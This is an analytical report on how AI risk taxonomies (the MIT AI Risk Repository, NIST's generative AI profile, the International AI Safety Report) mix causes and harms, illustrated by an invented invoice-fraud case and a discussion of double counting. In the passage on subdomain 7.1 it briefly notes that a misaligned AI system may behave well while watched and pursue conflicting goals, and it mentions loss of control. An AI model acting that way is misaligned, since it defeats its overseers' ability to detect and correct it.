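# Mixing Causes and Harms in AI Risk Classification

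## Causes, events and harms in risk analysis

A classification of AI risks sorts the ways in which artificial intelligence can fail or do damage into categories. Companies check their products against such lists, and regulators and researchers use them to decide what deserves attention. Many of the lists include both causes of harm and the harms themselves. For example, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts some 1,500 risks from earlier documents into 24 lower-level categories, among them "Lack of capability or robustness" and "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". Robustness means that a system keeps working reliably when conditions change or when somebody tries to trick it. A system without it is easier to deceive, and deceiving a system is one way to commit fraud. A lack of robustness can therefore lead to fraud, yet the repository lists the two as if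 they were the same kind of item.

A list that mixes causes and harms might count the same harm twice, obscure how one thing leads to another, or lead people to put safeguards in the wrong place. It is hard to judge whether these problems occur when "risk" can mean either a cause or a result, so the terms need to be defined first.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a firm uses an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks largely on its own) to pay its invoices. An employee must approve each payment before the money leaves. Criminals send the firm 1,000 forged invoices a year, and the firm pays 40 of them at $10,000 each, for a yearly loss of $400,000. In 30 of those cases, the agent accepts the forgery and the employee approves the payment without checking. In the other 10, a flaw in the agent's software lets the criminals release the payment directly, without the employee's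 approval.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007, revised 2022) distinguishes five technical meanings of the word. A risk can be an unwanted event that may or may not occur, as when people call lung cancer a risk for smokers, or the cause of such an event, as when they call smoking a health risk. It can also be the probability of the event, or that probability multiplied by a measure of severity. The fifth meaning, from decision theory, concerns choices with known probabilities and doesn't matter for lists of risks. In the firm's case, "risk" can correctly refer to fraud (the event), the agent's weak robustness (the cause), the 4 percent probability that a forged invoice gets paid, or the expected loss of $400 per forged invoice.

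This mostly explains the puzzle. In ordinary English, "lack of robustness" and "fraud" are both risks, just as smoking and lung cancer are, so putting them in one list doesn't misuse the word.

The word "hazard" has the same problem. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2013) notes in its technical vocabulary that English speakers may qualify the word by the hazard's origin, as in "toxic hazard", or by the expected harm, as in "drowning hazard". The problem is worse in French, where *risque* can mean either the hazard or the combination of probability and severity.

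### The terms in the standards

Standards bodies have tried to give each link its own name. ISO's general standard, *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or combined with others. An event is an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances", and a consequence is the outcome of an event that affects objectives. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies risk.

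These terms cover most of the invoice story. The agent's gullibility, the employee's habit of approving unread, and the software flaw are risk sources. The payment of a forged invoice is the event, and the missing $10,000 is the consequence. The approval step is a control. ISO adds that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume, as in the 30 cases.

ISO notes that an event can have several causes and several consequences, and that an event can itself be a risk source. "Cause" and "harm" therefore describe an item's position in a sequence. For example, paying a forged invoice is the result of a successful deception, but it is also a cause if the firm then misses its payroll because of the payment. A critic who objects that a list mixes causes and harms therefore has to specify the sequence. Within a given sequence, though, the order is fixed, and in the 30 cases the agent's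 mistake comes before the loss.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, is written for people who draft safety standards and starts its definitions from harm. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous event is one that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the firm, these would be the flow of forged invoices to an easily deceived agent, the payment of one of them, and the chance of getting the bank to recall the money.

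On this definition, a risk is always the risk of some harm. "Lack of robustness" by itself is a hazard, and stating its risk requires saying what it might lead to and how bad that would be.

The European Union's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same way, in the text of the European Commission's *Article 3* as of May 2026. The article defines 68 terms, but harm is not one of them. The closest term is "serious incident", which means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results. Two of these, death or serious harm to health and serious harm to property or the environment, resemble Guide 51's harms. The others are serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Act defines "systemic risk" by both its source and its effects. Such a risk must be specific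 to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and must have a significant impact on the EU market.

### Where the definitions part

Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, sorts these definitions into two families. Organisational definitions, such as the one in ISO 31000, cover uncertain effects on the organisation, which may be gains as well as losses. Product-safety definitions, such as those in Guide 51 and the AI Act, cover the harm a product may do to individuals and society. The difference matters in practice because the methods that make a product work as intended may not stop it from hurting people. For example, an AI system can be technically sound and profitable and still leave some of its users addicted.

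The invoice example fits one family better than the other. Losing $400,000 plainly affects the firm's objectives. It is less clear whether the loss counts as harm under Guide 51, since nobody gets hurt and stolen money is damage to property only on a generous reading.

Writers on AI have also used "hazard" for opposite ends of the sequence. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, use it to mean essentially the same as "risk source", and infer from their definitions that risk sources are "causally upstream of harms". Leone de Castris has a table of risk sources and the hazards they lead to, which include inaccurate outputs and damage to property. Damage to property would be a harm under Guide 51. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, adopts both ISO 31000's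 "risk source" and Guide 51's "hazard", and concedes that telling hazards from other risk sources is partly subjective. Chin chooses to treat a model's capabilities as the hazard when they have both good and bad uses. A model that could help to make a biological weapon is then the hazard, the release of the weapon is the event, and mass injury and death are the consequence.

The loosest definition of risk matters most for AI lists. It comes from a glossary published by the Society for Risk Analysis (2018), a scholarly association. Earlier attempts to agree on a single vocabulary had failed, and the glossary's committee judged that one unified set of definitions was "not realistic". It instead offered seven qualitative definitions of risk and kept them separate from the ways of measuring it. The first is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence". Slattery and colleagues adopted this definition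 and added that the occurrence must relate to developing or deploying AI.

An "unfortunate occurrence" can be almost any step in the sequence from cause to harm. The agent's misreading of an invoice, the payment and the loss all qualify. The definition doesn't require the occurrence to end in harm or have a severity. The glossary's other terms don't separate these steps either, because its "consequences" include events and barriers (safeguards that stop a sequence or limit its results) as well as outcomes. The wide definition was sensible for a team that wanted to collect other people's risks as those people had described them, and Guide 51's definition would probably have excluded much of that material. But a list built on the wide definition will mix causes and harms unless someone separates them afterwards. Gipiškis and colleagues remark that their "risk sources" correspond to the MIT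 repository's "risks".

Causes are also sometimes listed as harms. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, give two good examples, a Microsoft taxonomy that counts "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm and a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that lists "security breaches" next to monetary loss. Pownall and Kanayama's remedy is less convincing, because it distinguishes risks from harms only by time. They call a negative impact a risk if it lies in the future and a harm if it has already happened. But the flaw in the firm's software exists today and is not a harm, while losing the money that criminals will steal through it next year is a type of harm, even though it hasn't happened yet.

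Simpler terms are enough for comparing lists. A *mechanism* is anything that helps to produce a harm, whether the term used in a given standard is "risk source" or "hazard". An *event* links the mechanism to the harm, and a *harm* is damage or loss to people, property, society or the environment. Together, the mechanism, event and harm form a *causal chain*. *Risk* is the possibility of harm, which analysts usually measure by the harm's likelihood and severity. A *flat scheme* is a classification that places categories side by side without recording which leads to which.

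### What a classification is for

Whether a mixed flat scheme is bad depends on what people use it for. The least demanding use is finding risks. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue as a checklist to make engineers less likely to overlook something. They say that their categories are only an aid to searching and that some of them overlap. Overlap matters little for this purpose. An engineer at the invoice firm who finds the same problem under both "robustness" and "fraud" loses a few minutes, and finding it under either category is enough.

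Slattery and colleagues counted how many of their 24 categories each of the earlier frameworks covered, and found an average of 8. This average depends on how the categories are divided and on how coders classify an item that fits two of them.

Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000), in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, argue that any practical ranking has to group hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that defining these categories requires value choices that can change the result. For example, the invoice firm could list "invoice fraud" as one entry costing $400,000 a year, or split it by mechanism into two entries of $300,000 and $100,000. If late-payment penalties cost the firm $350,000 a year, fraud ranks first as a single entry, but the penalties rank first when fraud is split, even though the losses are the same.

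The last use, choosing safeguards, depends on the chain itself. Guide 51 puts designing the hazard out first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because even well-designed guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. People can't follow this order unless they know what the hazard is, and they can't learn that from the name of a harm.

Slattery and colleagues recommend their repository for several of these jobs, including checklists for design reviews, audits, and decisions about where to spend resources. They also acknowledge that it doesn't capture the likelihood of risks, their severity, or the interactions between them. These omissions matter much more for deciding where to spend resources than for writing a checklist.

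An old rule of logic is to divide things into classes by one principle at a time. A librarian who sorts books into novels, hardbacks and French books breaks this rule, and a French hardback novel belongs in all three classes. The three principles work if the librarian applies them in turn, such as fiction first and then language, or gives every book a separate label for each. The mistake is mixing them in a single set of classes. A list of AI risks that includes both "lack of robustness" and "fraud" has the same defect, because lack of robustness is a fault inside the system and fraud is a harm that people suffer.

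Environmental regulators faced this problem decades before people classifying AI risks did. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Unfinished Business*, which ranked environmental problems by the risks they posed so that money could go to the worst ones first. According to *Comparative Risk Projects* (Konisky, 1999), the agency based its list on its own laws and programmes, though it could have divided the problems by pollutant, source, pathway (such as air or water), or who or what was exposed. The resulting list put air pollutants alongside oil spills, mining waste, consumers and workers. In 1990 the agency's Science Advisory Board objected that this approach gave no consistent basis for comparison and did not address double counting.

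However, the EPA chose this list because every entry on it fell within the agency's jurisdiction and staff could easily match the results to the budget. A list by pollutant alone would have been more logically consistent, but it would have made more work for the people who allocated the money. Konisky reports that, despite the criticism, *Unfinished Business* became the model for many later rankings, including most of those by the EPA's regional offices.

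## How causes and harms came to share one list

The EPA took its categories from its own laws and programmes, while the MIT repository's categories come from other people's lists of AI risks, many of which already mixed causes with harms. Slattery and colleagues found 74 documents that classify AI risks, all but five of them published after 2020, and copied 1,725 risks from them into a database, keeping the original wording where possible.

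These documents differ on what counts as a risk, and only twelve of them explicitly define the word. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defines AI risks as potential negative or harmful outcomes, which would cover fraud but not weak robustness. A report on public chatbots by the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, defines a risk as the bad outcome together with the faults in the chatbot that contributed to it, so a fault and the fraud it makes possible are one risk. Some documents deliberately deal with causes, such as *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, a 2022 article by Steimers and Schneider. The team therefore had to find categories for causes as well as harms.

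### The two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues noticed that the documents were of two kinds. Some explained in broad terms how, when or why a risk arises, while others listed specific hazards and harms without exploring the causes. Neither approach could replace the other, because specific risks often did not fit under the broad causes, and the broad causes were too vague to identify specific risks. The team therefore built two taxonomies and tried to classify every risk under both.

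The first, the Causal Taxonomy, consists of three questions. Each has two main answers, plus an "other" option for cases that are mixed or ambiguous. The team could answer the questions for 1,480 of the 1,725 risks.

| Variable | Question | Answers, with their share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Is the risk an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
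| Timing | Does the risk occur before or after deployment? | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

Deployment here means that end users, not just the developers, are using the product. The most common combination of answers, a human acting intentionally after deployment, accounts for 18 percent of the risks. An AI system acting unintentionally after deployment is second, with 14 percent.

None of the three questions is about the mechanism. The weak robustness of the invoice firm's payment agent would probably be classified as AI, unintentional and after deployment. A chatbot that gives a patient wrong advice about a drug would get the same three answers. The answers cover who or what acted, whether the result was expected, and when it happened, but an engineer would learn almost nothing from them about how to repair the agent. The repository can therefore record a mechanism such as weak robustness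 only in the other taxonomy.

That other taxonomy, the Domain Taxonomy, has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into the 24 subdomains. The team placed each of 1,506 risks in the single most relevant category, although they acknowledge that many risks span several.

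The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives a one-line summary of each domain, and the summaries rest on different principles. Domain 4 covers intentional misuse by "bad actors", so it is defined by who acts and why. Domain 6 covers AI's impact on society, the economy, governance and the environment, so it is defined by what is affected. Domain 7 covers systems that are unsafe, misaligned, fragile or dangerously capable, so it is defined by the condition of the system. This has the same fault as sorting books into novels, hardbacks and French books, because one item can fit every category. For example, an easily deceived system (domain 7) can help a criminal (domain 4) do economic damage (domain 6).

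### Revising the categories until the risks fit

The team divided risks on three principles without setting out to. This was a fairly natural result of their method, best-fit framework synthesis, which other researchers had developed for reviewing medical literature. In this method, researchers sort their material into the categories of a published framework, look for themes in whatever does not fit, and change the framework to include those themes. They repeat this until all the relevant material has a place.

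This is much faster than building categories from nothing, and it keeps the result close to a familiar framework. One drawback, which Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, is that the starting framework becomes a "lens" that shapes how the researchers see everything else. Another, which they don't discuss, is that the researchers stop once every item has a category, so they can add a new category even if it is a different kind of thing from the existing ones.

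The Causal Taxonomy started from *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The paper describes eight ways an AI system could become dangerous, each combining a time (before or after deployment) with one of four causes: somebody's purpose, somebody's mistake, the environment, or the system itself. The team turned this scheme into three variables called cause, intent and timing, and three members tried them out on some of the collected risks.

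In the first round, the coders found it hard to say where the cause of a risk began and ended, since intent and timing seemed to be parts of it too. They had mostly been recording who acted, so they renamed the variable from "cause" to "actor". An expert reviewer later objected that this confused agents with tools, since people kill people with guns but guns are not actors, and "actor" became "entity". These reasonable changes made the variable easier to code, but they also left the Causal Taxonomy without a variable for causes in general, which might have included weak robustness or poor regulation.

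The Domain Taxonomy began as *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, published in 2022 by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind. Slattery and colleagues call it their "initial best-fit framework of consequences". It had six areas and 20 subcategories. Three areas had "harms" in their names, but the others were "discrimination, hate speech and exclusion", "information hazards" and "malicious uses", so even the starting framework was not purely a list of harms. It included hardly anything about defects in the systems themselves.

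In the first round, one member of the team tried to fit 100 of the collected risks into these areas. The risks that most often did not fit concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, or vulnerabilities that threatened their performance. The team added a seventh domain for them, first called "AI system capability & safety". Its subcategories included AI pursuing its own goals, failure from lack of capability or robustness, and lack of transparency. They also added "race dynamics and competitive pressure" and "governance failure" to the domain for environmental and socioeconomic risks, and security vulnerabilities to the domain for information. The team thus added five of the eight subdomains that the table below classes as mechanisms in a single round, because some of the first 100 risks did not fit into a taxonomy of consequences.

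In the second round, which covered another 100 risks, the team mostly renamed and merged categories. The third round covered the remaining 577. In that round the team noticed that "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covered both what a system does, such as acting against its designers' intentions, and what it is able to do, such as persuading people or helping to build weapons. They split the subdomain, creating 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". A critic of mixed lists would want this kind of distinction, but the team applied it within one subdomain and not to the whole list. Multi-agent risks, which appear in none of the three rounds, later brought the total to 24 subdomains.

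The team thus settled nearly all the categories using 777 risks, fewer than half of the 1,725 now in the database. The later material evidently fit them with little trouble, which suggests that the taxonomy works well as a filing system.

The case for adding domain 7 is also strong. It holds 26 percent of the classified risks, and a pure taxonomy of harms would have had no place for them. At least one of these risks appears in 78 percent of the documents, slightly more than for any other domain. Putting this material next to the harms was better than leaving it out. The team could also have given mechanisms their own taxonomy, but coders and readers would then have had a third set of categories to learn.

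### "Consequent harms" or "hazards and harms"

The paper's description of the Domain Taxonomy does not fully reflect these revisions. In the introduction, Slattery and colleagues write that it "captures consequent harms", and in their summary they describe it as classifying risks by their effects. In the results, they write that it "catalogs hazards and harms associated with AI". If "hazard" has its usual meaning in safety standards, a potential source of harm, the description in the results includes causes, which the other two exclude.

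When the team explain the two families of earlier frameworks, they even put both ideas in one sentence, describing the domain frameworks as focused on "outcomes: specific hazards and harms". The examples that follow "consequent harms" in the introduction also mix the two, with weapons development alongside privacy and economic harm. Developing a weapon is an action, and the harm comes when someone uses it.

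On a charitable reading, the word "consequent" could be accurate, because every item in a causal chain after the first is a consequence of something. Weak robustness, for example, is a consequence of developers' choices about design and training data. The Causal Taxonomy records whose decision or action led to a risk, so the Domain Taxonomy might simply record whatever came next. This reading is coherent and fits how the coders worked, but it doesn't justify the word "harms", because what comes next may still be several steps away from anybody getting hurt.

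In the supplementary tables from the repository's team, 19 percent of the risks fall under "Socioeconomic & environmental harms." About 5 of those 19 percentage points come from two of the heading's six subdomains, competitive dynamics and governance failure, which are causes rather than harms. Quoting the 19 percent as a measure of how much the literature discusses socioeconomic and environmental damage would therefore overstate it by about a third.

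### Sorting the 24 subdomains

The table below sorts the subdomains into mechanisms, misuse events, harms and unclear cases. Slattery and colleagues do not label their subdomains this way. The grouping is this report's own, based on the names and descriptions in their paper. The percentages are their figures for each subdomain's share of the classified risks.

An entry is a mechanism if it could be present for a whole year and leave nobody worse off. For example, a payment agent can be easy to deceive during a year in which nobody sends it a forgery. A harm, by definition, leaves somebody or something worse off. A misuse event is a deliberate act in which people use AI against others or for an unfair advantage. "Unclear" covers entries that combine two of these categories or fit none of them well.

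| Subdomain | Share | Sort | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | Harm | Some groups get worse treatment |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 8% | Unclear | An event that may or may not hurt the reader |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | 1% | Unclear | A property of the system, described with its effects |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy by obtaining, leaking, or correctly inferring sensitive information | 5% | Harm | People lose their privacy |
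| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 7% | Unclear | A mechanism and a misuse event in one entry |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 3% | Unclear | An accidental event; harm depends on who believes it |
| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | 1% | Harm | Damage to society |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | 6% | Misuse event | People use AI to manipulate or watch others |
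| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 5% | Misuse event | People use AI to attack |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | 5% | Misuse event | People use AI to cheat |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | Mechanism | A habit that lets errors through |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | Harm | People lose control over their lives |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 4% | Unclear | A cause and its effect in one entry |
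| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 4% | Harm | People lose jobs, pay or decent conditions |
| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 2% | Harm | Creators lose income and recognition |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 1% | Mechanism | A race makes unsafe releases more likely |
| 6.5 Governance failure | 4% | Mechanism | Weak rules let other problems through |
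| 6.6 Environmental harm | 4% | Harm | Emissions and depleted resources |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 7% | Mechanism | The goals come before any damage |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 5% | Mechanism | Harm requires someone or something to use them |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 8% | Mechanism | A defect that may never matter |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | 3% | Mechanism | Errors become harder to find |
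| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | <1% | Unclear | The possible victim is the AI system |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 3% | Mechanism | Interactions that can cascade into failures |

The numbering follows the published paper. Subdomains 4.2 and 4.3 are swapped on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, which matters when comparing studies by subdomain number.

Under this sorting, eight subdomains are mechanisms, with about 35 percent of the risks, and seven are harms, with about 25 percent. Three are misuse events, with 16 percent, and six are unclear, with 23 percent. Many of these placements are debatable, but the overall picture doesn't depend on them much. Even if every unclear subdomain were a harm, harms would make up only about half of the risks in a taxonomy meant to capture "consequent harms".

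The coverage figures also suggest that the subdomains are not all harms. The catalogue of risk sources by Gipiškis and colleagues covers 20 of the 24 subdomains, more than any other document. This is weak evidence, since a long catalogue will cover more categories of any kind, but a catalogue of sources would be unlikely to cover the most subdomains if they were all harms.

Basic harms such as injury to health and damage to property, which come first in ISO/IEC Guide 51's definition of harm, also have no subdomains of their own. They appear only in the descriptions of other entries, such as 3.1, which mentions the physical, emotional or material harm that can follow from a false belief. The invoice firm could file its gullible agent under 7.3, the employee who approves payments unread under 5.1 and the software flaw under 2.2, but the lost $400,000 has no obvious place except as part of the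 fraud.

### Placements that could go the other way

Fraud (4.3) is debatable because the word can mean either the act or the loss. The description fits the act better, since it covers using AI to gain a personal advantage by cheating, scams, blackmail or manipulation. One of its examples is plagiarism, where it can be hard to name anyone who loses money. A reader who thinks of fraud mainly as a loss could move 4.3 to the harms, which would raise the share of harms from 25 to 30 percent.

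The same description requires the wrongdoers to use AI, but the criminals in the invoice firm's case deceive somebody else's AI and may have forged the invoices by hand. If they did, a coder who followed the wording strictly would have to put the case elsewhere. It might fit subdomain 7.3, whose longer description includes failures that malicious attackers cause with misleading inputs.

After the first round of building the taxonomy, the team gave autonomous weapons their own entry in domain 7, as a kind of unsafe system. In the final version they moved the weapons to 4.2, because they regard most of the danger as coming from the deliberate decisions of the people who control them. The team add that such weapons can also fail through weak robustness or loss of control, in which case the harm would not be limited to misuse. Each placement is sensible for a different chain of events.

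The description of security vulnerabilities and attacks (2.2) starts with exploitable weaknesses, which are mechanisms, but most of the risks in this subdomain are probably attacks. The coders attributed 78 percent of the subdomain's risks to humans and marked 75 percent as intentional, and programmers rarely create security flaws on purpose. A vulnerability can exist for years before anyone attacks it, so the two need different labels.

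False information (3.1) is unclear partly because the team merged two of Weidinger's categories. Her framework had one entry for the event of spreading false information and another for the material harm this causes, for example in medicine or law. After the first round of revisions, only the event had its own entry, and the harm became part of the description. An inaccurate answer does no damage if nobody believes it, although one could argue that a false belief already harms the person who holds it.

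Whether privacy (2.1) counts as a harm depends on the definition of harm. A leak of medical records breaches a person's rights even if no one misuses the records, and the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under Guide 51, the leak would be an event rather than a harm, and harm would occur only if the leak led to something like identity theft.

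Overreliance (5.1) is a cause of harm when an employee approves an invoice without reading it. But the description also includes emotional dependence on an AI system, and a person who withdraws from friends because of a chatbot is already being harmed. Ideally, this subdomain would be split in two. Power centralization (6.1) has a similar problem because its description includes concentrated power, the unequal benefits it leads to, and the greater inequality in society that follows. Some people would consider concentrated power bad in itself, while others would object only to what powerful people might do with it.

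Unequal performance (1.3) could count as a mechanism, because a speech recognition system might work better for some accents than for others and still leave every user better off than before. It could equally count as a harm if the people it works badly for have no alternative but to rely on it.

In domain 7, the contestable cases are 7.1 and 7.6. 7.1 fits best as a mechanism, because a misaligned system may behave well while people are watching, so the conflicting goals can exist before any damage. It is contestable because its description is about AI systems that *act* against human goals, which sounds like an event. 7.6, on multi-agent risks, includes both actual failures and the conditions for them. In one example the team cite, driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5 percent of scenarios. The clash of conventions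 is the mechanism, the blocked road is the event, and any harm would be to a patient waiting for the ambulance.

AI welfare (7.5) does not fit well in any domain. If AI systems can suffer, mistreating them is a harm, but most definitions of harm cover only people, property, society and the environment. The team put the topic in a domain about safety, reasoning that "safety" could include the safety of AI systems from humans. AI welfare accounts for less than 1 percent of the risks, so its placement has little effect on any total.

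### NIST's profile for generative AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024) mixes categories much as the MIT list does. It lists twelve risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Environmental impacts, for example, are harms. "Value chain and component integration", which means building a system out of other companies' data and software without vetting them properly, is a mechanism. "Confabulation", the confident production of false content, is an event or a defect, depending on whether it refers to a single false answer or the tendency to give them. "Data privacy" and "intellectual property" are things that need protection, rather than causes or harms.

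The names and definitions also differ. Six of the twelve definitions begin with eased access, eased production or a lowered barrier. For example, the name "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" suggests the harmful content itself, but the risk is defined as the eased production of and access to abusive imagery, which makes that content more common.

Unlike the MIT team, NIST openly acknowledges the mixture. It labels each risk "according to the outcome, object, or source of the risk", so some are risks "to" something and others are risks "of" or "from" something. It does not mark which kind of label each risk has, so readers have to work that out from the definitions. In a footnote, NIST suggests that organisations could regroup the risks as technical risks, misuse by humans, and risks to society or the wider ecosystem. Data privacy appears in all three groups. "Human-AI configuration",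 which includes relying too much on a system, appears only under misuse, so the invoice firm's inattentive employee would count as a misuser alongside people who produce abusive images.

In another footnote, NIST addresses the same difficulty as MIT's subdomain 1.3. NIST points out that calling something a harm assumes it leaves people worse off than some baseline. When the mechanism is a disparity between groups, people may disagree about the baseline and therefore about whether there is any harm. To avoid this problem, NIST chooses examples in which somebody ends up worse off than they would have been without any AI system. This test is useful and stricter than the one most lists apply, though it leaves out cases in which AI helps everyone but helps some groups much less.

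### The International AI Safety Report

The groups in NIST's footnote come partly from an interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of general-purpose AI written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides eight risks into three categories. Malicious use covers criminal activity and AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions cover reliability challenges and loss of control. Systemic risks cover labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy.

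The three categories are more consistent than they first appear, because each describes where a risk comes from. Malicious use starts with somebody's intention, and malfunctions start with a failing system. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, which is also a cause. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on a law firm's blog, shifts the emphasis from this cause to its effects by describing the third category as broader societal harms that result from deployment.

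The eight risks also mix causes and harms. Reliability challenges are mechanisms, cyberattacks are misuse events, and labour market impacts are harms, at least for the people who lose work or pay. The entry on human autonomy includes both a mechanism, automation bias, and a harm, loneliness among some users of AI companion apps. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, and it led the firm's employee to approve the 30 forged invoices unread. The 2025 edition covered several more topics that people usually name by what is damaged, such as privacy and the environment. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, not to separate causes from harms.

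Bengio and colleagues do not remark on the mixture when they introduce the categories in the *International AI Safety Report*, but they do warn readers about a related problem with the word "systemic". The EU's AI Act uses the word for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A model that helped one person release a dangerous virus could pose a systemic risk under the Act because of the size of the harm, but the report would class the case as malicious use because of how it began.

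## Double counting

The complaint that mixed lists count harms twice is about how people use the lists. The same harm can appear twice in a list without misleading anyone, but the repetition becomes a problem when somebody adds the categories together or ranks them against each other.

People might add up incidents, the losses from those incidents, or the probabilities of future incidents. Adding incidents and adding losses work in much the same way, since each loss belongs to an incident. Adding probabilities is trickier because it can give a wrong answer even when no categories overlap.

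### The invoice firm's 110 tags

Suppose the firm reviews the 40 forged invoices it paid last year using multi-label coding, which means tagging each payment with every category that fits. All 40 payments get the tag "fraud". The 30 that the agent accepted and the employee approved unread also get "weak robustness" and "overreliance". The 10 that criminals released through the software flaw also get "security flaw".

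| Tag | Payments | Loss | Chance per forged invoice | Share of losses prevented by removing this factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 40 | $400,000 | 4% | 100% |
| Weak robustness | 30 | $300,000 | 3% | 75% |
| Overreliance | 30 | $300,000 | 3% | 75% |
| Security flaw | 10 | $100,000 | 1% | 25% |
| Sum of the rows | 110 | $1.1 million | 11% | 275% |
| True total | 40 | $400,000 | 4% | 100% |

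The row for each tag is correct, but the sums are much too high because 30 of the payments have three tags and the other 10 have two. A manager who added up the second column would report a loss of $1.1 million to the board, when only $400,000 had left the bank.

The firm can easily avoid this mistake by counting payments instead of tags, but only because it has a record of each payment. Someone who saw just the totals for weak robustness, overreliance and the security flaw (30, 30 and 10) could tell only that there were between 30 and 70 payments. There would be 30 if the categories overlapped as much as possible and 70 if they did not overlap at all. Readers of a flat scheme that publishes only category totals have the same problem.

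Separating causes from harms removes only some of the double counting, because most incidents have several causes and many have several effects. If the firm dropped "fraud" and kept a pure list of mechanisms, it would still have 70 tags for 40 payments, because the agent's mistake and the employee's inattention both contributed to the same 30 losses. A pure list of harms can overlap too. For example, a patient whose medical record leaks might lose both privacy and a job.

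Even for clearly distinct risks, adding probabilities gives the correct chance of at least one occurring only if the risks cannot occur together. Suppose a firm has a 60 percent chance of suffering a fraud next year and a 50 percent chance of a power cut. Adding these gives an impossible 110 percent chance of at least one, because addition counts a year with both events twice.

### Shares that add up to 275 percent

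Epidemiologists routinely produce figures like the 275 percent in the last column of the table, and they have good reasons for accepting them. The figure looks like the worst of the errors because no one can prevent more than 100 percent of anything.

An attributable fraction is the share of cases of a disease that would not have occurred without a particular exposure, such as smoking. To calculate it, epidemiologists take the number of cases that occurred, subtract the number that would have occurred without the exposure, and divide the result by the number that occurred. If the firm had a robust agent, 10 of its 40 losses would remain, so the fraction for weak robustness is (40 − 10) / 40, or 75 percent. The same sum gives 75 percent for overreliance, because an employee who read the invoices would have stopped the same 30 payments. (This assumes that the criminals don't respond by trying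 another route. In medicine the hard part is usually estimating how many cases would have occurred anyway.)

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman explained why such fractions can add up to more than 100 percent. His 1976 article *Causes* described a disease as the product of "sufficient causes", each a set of conditions that together make the disease inevitable. Every condition in a set, called a component cause, is needed to complete it, so removing any one of them prevents all the cases the set would have produced.

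The firm's losses have two sufficient causes. The first, a forged invoice combined with an agent that is easy to deceive and an employee who doesn't check, led to 30 losses. Removing any one of its three components would have prevented them. The second, a forged invoice combined with the software flaw, led to the other 10, and removing either component would have prevented those. That makes 30 × 3 + 10 × 2, or 110 ways of preventing 40 losses, which is 2.75 per loss. So the 275 percent is the average number of factors per loss whose removal alone would have prevented it.

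Such a sum has no upper limit. If the firm noticed that its bank could also have stopped every payment by checking the payee's name, the total would rise to 375 percent without any change in the losses.

Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, is a real case of the same kind. People who have it cannot properly break down phenylalanine, which is in most protein. Without treatment, the build-up usually causes severe brain damage in children, but a diet low in phenylalanine, started soon after birth, largely prevents it. Nearly all of the damage is therefore attributable to the gene, and nearly all of it is also attributable to the diet. The damage cannot be divided between them, because neither would have caused it alone.

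The fractions mislead only when somebody reads them as parts of a whole. Suppose the firm's column adds up to 275 percent and a consultant rescales it to add up to 100. Weak robustness then gets 27 percent, and a reader of the chart would conclude that a better agent would save the firm about a quarter of its losses, when it would actually save three quarters.

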